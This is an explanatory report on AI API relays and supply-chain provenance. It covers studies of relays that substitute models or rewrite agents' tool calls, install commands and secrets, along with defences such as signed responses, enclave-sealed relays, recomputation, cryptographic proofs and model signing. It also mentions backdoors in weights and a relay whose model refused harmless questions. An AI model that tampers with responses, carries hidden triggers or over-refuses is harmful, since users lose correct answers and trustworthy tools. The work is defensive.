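| Liu and colleagues | 428 relays, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Relay altered a tool call | 9 of 428 |
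| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays with English websites and card or PayPal payment | Accuracy differed for at least one model in the first round | 9 of 20 |

A combined rate of 29 in 472, or 6 per cent, would not describe any group of relays or any one kind of failure. Most of the total would come from the 428 relays, which that study did not test for substitution. The separate rates don't contradict one another, because a relay can steal passwords or alter commands whether or not it supplies the right model.

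None of the samples was random. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services with a wide range of models. Wu and colleagues excluded relays that required cryptocurrency or a large deposit, and added more relays after a pilot study of cheaper ones. So the results can't show what share of all relays substitute models, and that share would probably change within months.

### Why a failed test does not prove fraud

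A relay can run the right model and still fail an audit because it gives the model different instructions. While developing their questions, Wu and colleagues removed an instruction that told models to decline when they did not know an answer. The official Opus 5 then got 20 of 40 questions right instead of 6. In the main test, one relay appeared to add a coding assistant's standing instructions to requests. It reported nearly 60,000 extra tokens and scored 78 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the official service. Those instructions might explain the whole gap.

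Safety filters can have a similar effect. Another relay was flagged because 29 of its 135 replies were refusals to answer harmless questions, compared with one from the official provider. When the researchers left out the refusals, the difference disappeared. Reduced reasoning, reused answers and unfamiliar settings could also cause such differences.

Whether a substitution is fraud also depends on what the operator knew and promised. The operator may have bought access from another relay that switched the model, or may have told customers that the service sometimes falls back to another model. Proving a substitution would require evidence from inside the service, or a technical guarantee such as a signed response or attestation from protected hardware.

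Customers don't need such proof to stop using a relay. If it repeatedly scores 58 points below the official service, it is unsuitable for work that depends on the named model, whatever the cause. A small gap warrants another test with the same questions and fresh answers from the official service. Passing is weaker evidence than failing badly, because a test can miss a similar substitute model, infrequent substitution or a delayed attack.

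### When the official provider changes or withdraws a model

Official providers may update a model while keeping its name, so customers can lose the model they tested even without any deception. Cai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that tracked changes in ChatGPT's abilities over time. Where a provider offers dated versions, choosing one makes an unnoticed update less likely, but only until the provider retires that version.

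Small changes are difficult to confirm. Over less than three weeks, official Astra's score on Wu and colleagues' questions varied between 95 and 99 per cent, which could be ordinary variation between answers. A firm that wants to notice a change needs to keep its own questions and earlier answers. Once a provider retires a private model, nobody can collect new reference answers from it, so those records may be the only basis for comparison.

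Providers can also remove features that auditors use. According to Cai and colleagues, several companies withdrew or restricted a setting after researchers used it to reconstruct models' detailed word probabilities. The companies had reason to protect their models, but the change left auditors with less information.

A provider can also withdraw access from a particular company. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, after SpaceX bought the company. It proposed 12 November as the final date. Developers who use OpenAI's models through Cursor would then have to choose another model or another tool. Their earlier tests of code quality and invented package names would not apply to the replacement, although the editor might look the same.

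Relays are even less dependable. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote their paper. One relay in the October tests disabled three of the researchers' keys after safety refusals, and Wu and colleagues could not determine why. A relay also depends on official accounts that it may have no right to resell, so a provider that enforces its terms can cut off all of the relay's customers at once.

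A team that loses access to a model and has no replacement ready may turn to the first relay that still offers a model under the old name. A firm can prepare by testing a second model in advance and repeating its security tests whenever the model changes. For work that must not change unexpectedly, it can download an open model, record the digest and run the model itself, though it then has to maintain the computers and accept that the model may perform worse on some tasks.

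## Proving which model answered: signed responses and protected hardware

Statistical audits can't prove which model answered, so stronger evidence has to come from whoever ran the model or relayed its answer. Researchers have proposed four kinds of evidence, which differ in who must cooperate and what the customer still has to trust.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What the customer still trusts |
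|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The official provider | The provider's word about its own model |
| Relay sealed in protected hardware | The relay | The hardware's maker, the relay's code and the official provider |
| Recomputation | The service, which reveals its settings, and someone who holds the model's weights | Whoever repeats the computation |
| Cryptographic proof | Whoever runs the model | The mathematics, and that the published fingerprint belongs to the right model |

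### Why encryption stops at the relay

TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web traffic, also lets the customer check the name of the computer at the other end of the connection. If the customer uses a relay, that computer is the relay. The relay decrypts whatever it forwards, so it can rewrite everything that passes between the customer and the official provider even when its connections to both are secure.

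Checks on the customer's computer don't make up for this. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with altered responses. None resisted without added safeguards, and an allow-list and a reviewing model helped only partly. Encrypting the whole message between the customer and the official provider would stop the relay from reading or altering it, but the relay needs to read some of it, such as the model's name, to route the request.

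### Signed responses

The official provider signs the answer with a secret key, and a small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before an agent acts on the answer. The relay can still read the answer but cannot change it without being detected. The protection this gives depends on what the provider signs.

| Part of the exchange | What a relay can do if the signature leaves it out |
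|---|---|
| Request | Ask a different question, or add instructions, and return the genuine answer to that |
| Model identity | Ask the provider's cheapest model and sell the answer as the most expensive one's |
| Tool calls | Change the command that an agent will run |
| Answer text | Change the install command that a person will copy |
| A number used only once | Return an old signed answer to the same question |
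| End of the answer | Cut off a warning in the last sentence |
| Token counts | Overstate the bill |

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing the session and turn, a digest of the request, and a digest of the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, token counts or identity fields. To detect a switch of models, the scheme relies on the customer already holding the right key, so that an answer signed with another key fails the check. If a provider uses one key for all its models, the check won't reveal a switch between them unless the signed request includes the model's name.

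Luo and colleagues leave the text out of the signature because honest relays may reorder fields or change the spacing, and either would break a signature over the exact characters. For the same reason, they convert the tool calls to a standard form before signing them. The signature protects an agent that acts through tool calls, but not a developer who copies a command from the text.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, instead puts the whole response into a standard form, so the signature covers the text too. A trusted relay that makes a real change, such as removing private details, has to sign a record of it. For an answer that arrives in pieces, the design computes a running digest:

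*C*ᵢ = SHA-256(*C*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *H*ᵢ)

Here SHA-256 is a standard way to compute digests, and *H*ᵢ is the digest of piece *i* and its position. The starting value depends on the request. Removing, changing or reordering any piece changes the last value, which the provider signs. The provider can also sign intermediate values, which helps an agent that starts acting before the answer is complete.

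A relay could remove the signature, so the customer's program must be configured in advance to require one on this provider's answers. The program also needs the provider's public key from somewhere the relay doesn't control, such as the provider's own website or the program's installer. The relay can still block an answer, but the customer will notice.

In tests, the program Luo and colleagues used rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 genuine ones in one benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to requests that typically took almost 18 seconds. The researchers ran the signing software themselves, on one relay program, and tested only reordered fields and changed spacing. Relays that translate between providers' formats might cause false alarms.

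A signature can expose a dishonest relay but not a dishonest provider. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### Sealing a relay in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor area whose contents the computer's operator cannot read or alter. An operator could still load dishonest code into it, so the customer needs to know which program is inside. Remote attestation answers this in four steps:

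1. The hardware measures the program as it loads, by computing a digest of it.
2. The customer's computer sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs the measurement together with that number and a digest of the certificate that the enclave uses for its encrypted connection.
3. The customer's computer checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. It also checks the number, which rules out an old reply, and the certificate, which ties the reply to this connection.
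4. If everything matches, the customer's computer sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The expected measurement is useful only if someone has read the program it belongs to. Xie, Wu and colleagues kept the sealed part of their relay, AEGIS, to 851 lines of code (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, June 2026). Customers can read the source, build the program themselves and confirm that they get the same measurement. The operator also has to enter each version in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a special version.

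To test whether such a check is practical, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. That is encouraging for a small program, but a malicious author would try harder to hide the faults.

The sealed part of AEGIS forwards requests and answers unchanged to destinations fixed in its code. Accounts and billing stay outside, where the operator sees token counts but no text. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks that worked on an ordinary relay: changing a command, swapping a package, attacking only after a trigger, and copying secrets. AEGIS blocked all four.

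The sealed relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program without protection added 3.7 milliseconds, so the seal added about 2 milliseconds. The relay's total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte one. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. All 300 test requests to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini succeeded.

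The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed text from such patterns, and AEGIS doesn't yet disguise them. The protection also ends once the sealed relay forwards the request. OpenRouter is also a relay, so an intermediary can once again read any request sent there.

AEGIS therefore protects the path to the model but does not verify the model itself. To attest the model as well, a service has to run it inside protected hardware and include its weights in what the customer checks. Some services do this for models they host, which limits customers to those models.

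### Repeating the computation

Anyone who holds a model's weights can rerun a request and compare the results. Random sampling complicates this because the same model can give different answers to the same request.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of that freedom by having the service and the verifier use the same random seed, a number from which a program generates its random choices. At each position the model gives every possible token *i* a score, ℓᵢ. A common sampling method adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

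*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

With a shared seed, the service and the verifier add the same random numbers to the token scores. The verifier runs the service's answer through the reference model to find which token has the highest total at each position. If the service chose a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's total fell below the highest. A tiny gap suggests a near tie, while repeated large gaps suggest a different model or setting.

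Hardware affects which token is chosen in a near tie because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums differently depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they handle at once. One changed token can then alter the rest of an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

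Even so, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched in their experiments. Within 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Small changes were harder to detect when honest services used different GPUs. For one model, the normal variation between two types of GPU partly hid an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation isn't random. Results matched to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions, only batch size changes from moment to moment, and a service could record it as one extra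 number. Cankaya also built a program that reproduced the arithmetic of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need the same chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) takes another approach, changing the main calculations so that different GPUs give identical results.

Recomputing answers can take far fewer tests than comparing accuracy. Suppose a relay substitutes another model for one answer in ten, and recomputation detects every substitution. A verifier who checks 16 randomly chosen answers has a just over 80 per cent chance of finding at least one substitution (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). In the earlier example, an accuracy test needed about 810 questions on each side for about the same chance. This holds only if the relay does not know beforehand which answers the verifier will check.

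Recomputation can also find unintentional faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before the company found it. Signatures on those degraded answers would still have been valid.

For an open model, customers can do this now by setting the temperature to zero, so that no seed is needed. For private models such as Astra and Opus 5, the provider would have to give an independent auditor access to the weights.

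### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can let a customer check that a private model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It supplies a proof with each answer that the committed model produces that answer from that request. The customer can check the proof in milliseconds or seconds, but producing it takes much more computation than running the model.

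*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a November review, collected reported costs. *Sable* (2026) adds a newer system. These systems use different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only an idea of the range.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, up to 270 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds |
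| Attestable (company's own figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds |
| *Sable* (does not hide the weights) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds |

A proof for 500 tokens takes 10 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token and more than three minutes at 0.39 seconds per token. These delays may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but a provider that proved every answer would need many more machines. Song reports that FlashProve, another recent system, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to prove a computation as an ordinary service takes to process the same input.

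Providers can save work by proving only part of a computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into 163 parts. The prover had to commit to the values passed between the parts before learning which parts it had to prove. Committing to the values and proving five parts took 21 minutes. If only one of the 161 parts open to random selection was wrong, the check had a 1.9 per cent chance of including it. But a provider that used another model throughout would get far more parts wrong, so the method is much better at detecting full substitution than a small alteration.

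Many of these systems also base their proofs on a converted version of the model, because the proofs use whole numbers while models normally use rounded decimals. In a test by Lim and Yong, the converted model and the original chose the same next token about 85 per cent of the time. A valid proof can therefore apply to a model that behaves differently from the one that served the customer.

Song's design checks samples of the real computation. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check, and stricter settings require more computation.

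Accepting weaker guarantees can make verification much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM taking 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, while its own method committed to a run in about 6 milliseconds. That method's security depends partly on cryptography and partly on an observed difference between models' internal values.

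### Who offers this, and the objections

Some attested services are already on the market. Xie and colleagues name RedPill and Phala Network as commercial examples and OpenGradient as the developer of an open-source gateway. They criticise these gateways because customers can verify them only after sending the request, and because the sealed program is larger and changes what passes through it.

Official providers have made less progress. Luo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that providers attached no verifiable integrity tags to responses, and in November Song still described customers of private models as unable to check what ran. Customers therefore have the fewest ways to verify private models, where substitution can be most profitable.

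Someone with physical access to protected hardware may be able to break it. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through the processor's behaviour from their guarantees, and cite research that has broken some enclaves. They ran AEGIS on Amazon's cloud, where a relay's operator would not normally have physical access to the machine. An operator using its own computers would have that access, so customers should ask where a sealed relay runs.

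Song mainly objects that attestation moves trust to the hardware's maker, whose keys and firmware must be sound. It also ties a service to particular chips. A firm that would otherwise trust an unidentified relay operator is still better off relying on a large hardware company. A government that distrusts the company would gain much less, and might prefer recomputation or accept the extra computation that cryptographic proofs require.

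The commercial objection is harder to answer. Official providers have little reason to make relays safer, since some relays resell access without permission, and signed responses mainly help people who buy through relays. Luo and colleagues reply that signing adds little overhead and protects customers as soon as one provider adopts it. They also claim that a user can adopt the scheme alone, but that user would have no signatures to check until a provider joined.

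Sealed relays avoid this problem because the official provider doesn't have to change anything. An honest relay could use attestation to attract customers, and firms could require it in their contracts. A relay that profits from substituting models has a strong incentive to refuse, so attestation will put pressure on dishonest relays only if enough customers insist on it.

A customer with all this evidence can still receive a bad answer. Guan states that AEX does not prove an output true, and Xie and colleagues exclude harmful tool calls produced by the model itself. If the official model recommends a package that an attacker has registered, the provider will sign the recommendation and a sealed relay will deliver it unchanged. The signature would help an investigator trace the advice, but the developer would still have to check the package before installing it.

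## Provenance checks for packages, model files and plugins

Anyone who downloads a package, a model file or a plugin can compare its digest with the developer's record before running it. The comparison is only as reliable as the record, so users also need to know who made the record.

### Signing and checking one model

Suppose a company called Acme publishes a model as a folder containing the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign such a folder. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body under the Linux Foundation. The standard works with several kinds of keys, including those from Sigstore, a free public signing service. Following the procedure in Sigstore's *Overview*, Acme's signing program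 takes five steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file and writes the file names and digests in a list, the manifest.
2. It creates a secret key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, together with a token from a company such as Google or GitHub that confirms who is signing.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for a short time.
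4. The program signs the manifest with the secret key, then discards the key.
5. It records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Acme uploads the signature file with the model.

A user who downloads the model runs a checking program, which does the rest:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest, the certificate and the log entry.
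2. It compares the signer's identity with the one the user expects.
3. It computes the digest of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

The checking program verifies the signature before comparing digests, as in the instructions for the signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1*, because matching a forged list would prove nothing. Signing one list of digests instead of each file separately stops an attacker from combining Acme's new weights with settings from an older version. The program should also refuse files that aren't on the list, or an attacker could add a harmful script without changing the other files.

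If an attacker changes the weights on the hub, the digest no longer matches the manifest. If they change the manifest as well, Acme's signature no longer verifies. They can't steal the key Acme signed with, because Acme no longer has it. They could still offer an old, genuine version with a known flaw, so users need to know which version they want.

To sign an altered model as Acme, the attacker has to control the account Acme signs with, the company that confirms Acme's identity, or Fulcio. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who steals an account can sign anything that account is trusted to sign. Someone who controlled Fulcio could obtain a certificate in any name. Sigstore's *Security model* requires checking programs to reject certificates that are missing from a second public log, so a false certificate has to appear there to be accepted. But Acme has to watch the logs for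 signatures it didn't make, and by the time it finds one, users may have installed the model. An attacker who broke into Rekor could falsify the time of a signature or deny that a genuine one exists, but couldn't sign as Acme.

### When any valid signature will do

Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate from Sigstore. An attacker could download Acme's model, poison it, sign the result under their own account and upload it to a page that looks like Acme's. The signature would match the files, the certificate would be genuine and the log would contain an entry for the signature. A user who checks only that the signature is valid would accept the poisoned model, perhaps with more confidence than if it had no signature.

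Sigstore therefore advises users to decide, before checking a signature, which Sigstore service they trust, which company should have confirmed the signer's identity, and what that identity should be. The choice of service matters because anyone can run one, and a careless operator might issue certificates without checking identities. For software built automatically on GitHub, the identity is a web address that contains the project, the file with the build instructions, and the branch or tag. Checking programs also accept patterns for the identity, which can be too loose. For example, a pattern that allows any account name beginning with "acme" would accept "acme-models", which an attacker could register.

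The user must learn the signer's expected identity from somewhere the attacker can't change. In *The Importance of Verification*, Sigstore recommends that developers publish it in a prominent place that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table with the email address of the person who signs each release of Python. If a user copies the identity from the download page, an attacker who made that page will have supplied both the file and the identity.

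### Recording how a component was built

A signature identifies who signed a file but doesn't show how the signer made it. A build attestation records how the file was made. Many attestations use the in-toto format, whose statements have three parts: the names and digests of the files covered, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For a package, the claim can include the source code project, the exact version of the code and the build process. A signed model manifest contains little more than file names and digests.

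SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, grades how hard a provenance record is to forge. The levels below come from its *Build* track.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
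| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

The last requirement matters because a build runs a lot of third-party code. A malicious package that could read the signing key could sign a false record of the build. At level 3, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the build service to forge that record.

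Provenance checks work less well for models than for packages. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, described training provenance as a future step. A signed manifest shows that the weights haven't changed since the developer signed them, but not which data the developer trained them on. Even a truthful training record would only identify the dataset, and someone would still have to find any poisoned examples in it.

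### Rebuilding a package to check the record

An independent person can check a package by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the published file. A match is strong evidence that nobody added anything between the source and the download. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information from the registries and linked projects. They counted a match if the files were identical or differed only in material that doesn't run, such as documentation and timestamps.

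For packages without provenance, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Matched, of those completed | Matched, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | About 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | About 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |

The true rates are even lower, because the experiment excluded packages with no public source project to rebuild from. Depending on the registry, between 15 and 42 per cent of packages had no valid link to such a project.

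Packages with provenance matched much more often when rebuilt, but the provenance itself explains little of the difference. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without using the recorded provenance. Using it raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems the share fell slightly. Projects that publish provenance probably have more orderly builds in general.

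A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. In the cases examined closely, the most common cause was an ordinary difference in the version of a build tool or dependency. Some provenance records also pointed to the wrong version of the source, because the automated release process changed the code after the provenance system had recorded the starting version. Recording the tool versions and the final source would make rebuilding a more useful check.

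### Trusted publishing on PyPI and npm

A developer traditionally uploads packages with a token, a long password for programs, which is often stored in a build system for months. Anyone who steals the token can upload malware under the developer's name. Trusted publishing removes the need for this token. The developer tells the registry which automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity to the registry, which gives it a credential that soon expires.

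PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems followed that December, crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The proof of identity used for trusted publishing can also support an attestation. PyPI's attestations link a file to the project, workflow and source version that produced it (PyPI, 2024). npm creates provenance automatically when a public package comes from a public project through GitHub or GitLab, but not through CircleCI, another supported build service, so a missing attestation can have an innocent explanation.

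Setting up a trusted publisher doesn't disable the old upload tokens. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, objected to this and to the fact that someone who took over an account could switch trusted publishing off. It also complained that maintainers had to set up each package by hand, and judged the system not yet ready for critical projects.

npm has since answered some of this. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced a command for setting up many packages at once. Maintainers can now forbid tokens and require staging, in which the workflow uploads a release but a person must approve it with a second factor before the public can install it. Since September 2026, nobody can approve a staged package until a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations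 for npm* (2026). Staging would stop an attacker who controls only the workflow. It would do less against someone who controls the maintainer's account and second factor.

Most of these systems prove who published a package but not which registry delivered it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) lists only NuGet and Hex, a registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, as exceptions among those it compares. This matters to a firm that uses private packages, because an attacker can publish a public package with the same name as a private one, and the firm's installer may pick the attacker's version.

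### How many components have signatures, and who checks them

Adoption looks high or low depending on whether one counts uploads, active packages or all packages. PyPI has published figures for uploads in *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) and in its review of the year (2025). Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of packages across whole registries. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) covers an earlier step, the signing of individual changes to source code.

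| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI through trusted publishing, February 2024 | About 10% |
| The same, October 2025 | Over 25% |
| PyPI uploads with an attestation, 2025 | 17% |
| Packages whose latest release has an attestation, four registries, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with provenance, regular releases only | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance, regular releases only | 25.9% |
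| Changes that users pushed to GitHub themselves, correctly signed | 9.65% |

A quarter of new PyPI files come through trusted publishing, but few packages have attestations, partly because registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years. A developer is much more likely to find provenance for a popular, active package than for an obscure one that a model suggested.

Default settings seem to help adoption. Sigstore attributes the rapid early growth of attestations on PyPI to the standard GitHub workflow, which produces them without extra work for projects that use trusted publishing. Good figures are lacking on how many models and plugins are signed and what share of users verify any of these signatures.

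Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has offered an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Use of this rule is one indirect measure of how many projects check provenance. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that had switched it on, a tiny fraction of the millions of projects on GitHub. Private projects may use it too.

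### What an automatic check catches and what it blocks

The pnpm rule, which is meant to keep out attackers, is useful to study because it is applied automatically. Santos-Grueiro ran it on 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. It blocked the installation of 1.6 per cent of the popular packages and 7.6 per cent of the others. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix for an old version of semver, a package that compares version numbers, and a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance.

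He then reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of those releases. The others belonged to packages that had no earlier evidence to compare with. In a wider count of npm malware advisories, only 17.5 per cent of attacked packages had such evidence, and two campaigns accounted for about half of those packages. Attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by using the access they already had to add evidence of their own.

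Refusing any release less than a day old would have worked better, excluding 36 of the 41, and the pnpm rule flags the remaining five. But the comparison includes only releases that somebody found, so it can't show how well a delay works against malware that goes unnoticed for longer.

A firm can also record who signed earlier releases and raise an alert when the signer changes, as PyPI's *Security model and considerations* suggests. When Santos-Grueiro compared signers' full identities, 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two signed releases triggered an alert, largely because the identity includes the branch or tag, which often changes with each release. Ignoring the branch or tag cut the share to 13.9 per cent.

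### Plugins: who published them and which version runs

Publisher verification for plugins starts with the name. The official registry for MCP tool servers, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lets a publisher use a name based on a GitHub account or web domain only after proving control of that account or domain. This stops a stranger from publishing under a company's domain, but not from buying a similar one, and it doesn't show that the tool is safe. The registry lists servers but doesn't store their code, which usually comes from a package registry such as npm or PyPI, so a user has to check the package there as well.

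Pinning means using only the exact version that someone has reviewed, for example by keeping a copy of a skill and its digests. A version number is enough only if the registry never lets anyone replace the file published under it. For a skill that stays on GitHub, a firm should record the commit identifier, which is a digest of the content and its history, rather than a branch or tag, which can be moved. If a plugin's setup command names no version, it may fetch the newest package each time the plugin starts, so the firm has to pin that package too.

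GitHub warned in February 2026 that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even when the user had disabled installation scripts. npm added a setting to block such dependencies but left them allowed by default. Pinning one without first reading its code would only ensure that any harmful code in it ran on every install.

A tool server that runs on someone else's computer cannot be pinned this way, because its operator can change the code without changing its address. The user can save a digest of the tool descriptions and require a new review when they change. Small projects have begun to add signatures to this check. For example, Tako's *Sigstore keyless verification* describes a program that checks a signed list of tools against an identity chosen in advance. The operator could still change what a tool does without changing its description.

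Pinning also keeps old bugs. A firm that never updates a pinned version will miss security fixes, so firms need to review the changes between versions and update their pins regularly.

### Bills of materials for AI

A firm that has checked its components needs to know later where it used them. Two standards for bills of materials cover AI. SPDX 3.0, released by the Linux Foundation in 2024, has an AI profile with fields for a model's type, training, limitations and known safety risks, and it can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP, can list a model as a component and describe its performance and intended use. It can also list a remote API as a service, with the provider, the address and the data the application sends to it.

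How far anyone can check these entries varies with the component.

| Entry | What the list can contain | Whether the user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Name, version, supplier and digest | Yes, by computing the digest of the file |
| Training data | Names, sources and descriptions of datasets | Rarely, because the weights don't reveal what went into them |
| Remote API | Provider, address and model name | Only indirectly, because there is no file to compare |

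Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes that both standards record a model's ancestry but don't prove it cryptographically. A supplier can sign the whole list, which makes it harder to deny having made a claim, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes building up signed records of a model's origin and later changes, and leaves each user to decide which claims to require. These records would at least show who claimed that a model came from a particular dataset or an older model.

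### Legal duties and minimum contents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software products sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to take due care with third-party components and to draw up a bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. The bill must list at least the top-level dependencies, so it can omit the packages that those dependencies rely on. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask for it. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and meet the main requirements, including the bill of materials, from 11 December 2027.

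The Act doesn't specify how to describe a model's weights or training data. Developers who share open-source software without a commercial purpose are largely exempt, so a firm that builds their model or package into a product it sells has to check it.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published minimum contents for software bills of materials in 2021. They include each component's supplier, name and version, how the components depend on one another, and who made the list and when. In August 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a draft update that proposed adding each component's digest and licence, the tool that made the list, and the stage at which it was made. The digest would be the most useful addition for checking a model file, since two different files can have the same name and version. None of these fields describes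 training data, so a list could meet the minimum without identifying the data that shaped a model's behaviour.

### Which checks answer which threats

| Threat | Most useful check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered download | Recompute the digests and compare them with a signed list | The user takes the list from the attacker |
| False publisher | Compare the signer with an identity learned elsewhere | The user has never heard of the real publisher |
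| Stolen publishing credentials | Forbid tokens, require trusted publishing and have a person approve each release | The attacker controls the account and changes the settings |
| Compromised build | Use an isolated build service, or rebuild the package independently | The source code was already malicious |
| Malicious author | Review the code, run it in isolation and limit its access | The reviewer misses the harmful part |
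| Hidden behaviour in weights | Test the model and limit what it can do | The tests never include the trigger |

Provenance is the main defence against the first four threats but does almost nothing about the last two. This division isn't strict, because a compromised workflow can produce the same evidence as an uncompromised one. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher.

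### The case for provenance and the main objection

The best argument for provenance is that it helps people respond when something goes wrong. Suppose a firm with 200 applications learns that one version of a model contains a backdoor. If it has a bill of materials for each application, it can search for the model's digest and find the affected applications in minutes. Without those lists, it has to ask all its teams what they downloaded, and some won't remember. Attestations then help investigators trace the file back to its source and build, and the public log may show what else the same identity signed.

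Provenance also makes some attacks harder to carry out or easier to punish. SLSA argues that signed records from a hosted service deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. The records are less likely to deter a stranger with a disposable account.

The main objection to provenance checks is that they show who made a component, not whether it is trustworthy. PyPI acknowledges in its documentation that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". In an example from SLSA, the author of a popular browser extension sells it to someone who adds code to mine cryptocurrency at the users' expense. Provenance checks would not catch this, because the new owner follows every procedure and the records are accurate.

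The blog Adventures in Nodeland makes a stronger version of the objection about the March 2026 attack on axios, a popular JavaScript package. It argues that provenance would have identified the legitimate maintainer as the publisher, because the attacker had taken over a maintainer's session. Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction only partly supports this. The malicious releases lacked evidence that was present in earlier releases, so comparing the two would have flagged them. But the attacker controlled the account and could have replaced the trusted publisher, in which case the comparison might not have flagged anything.

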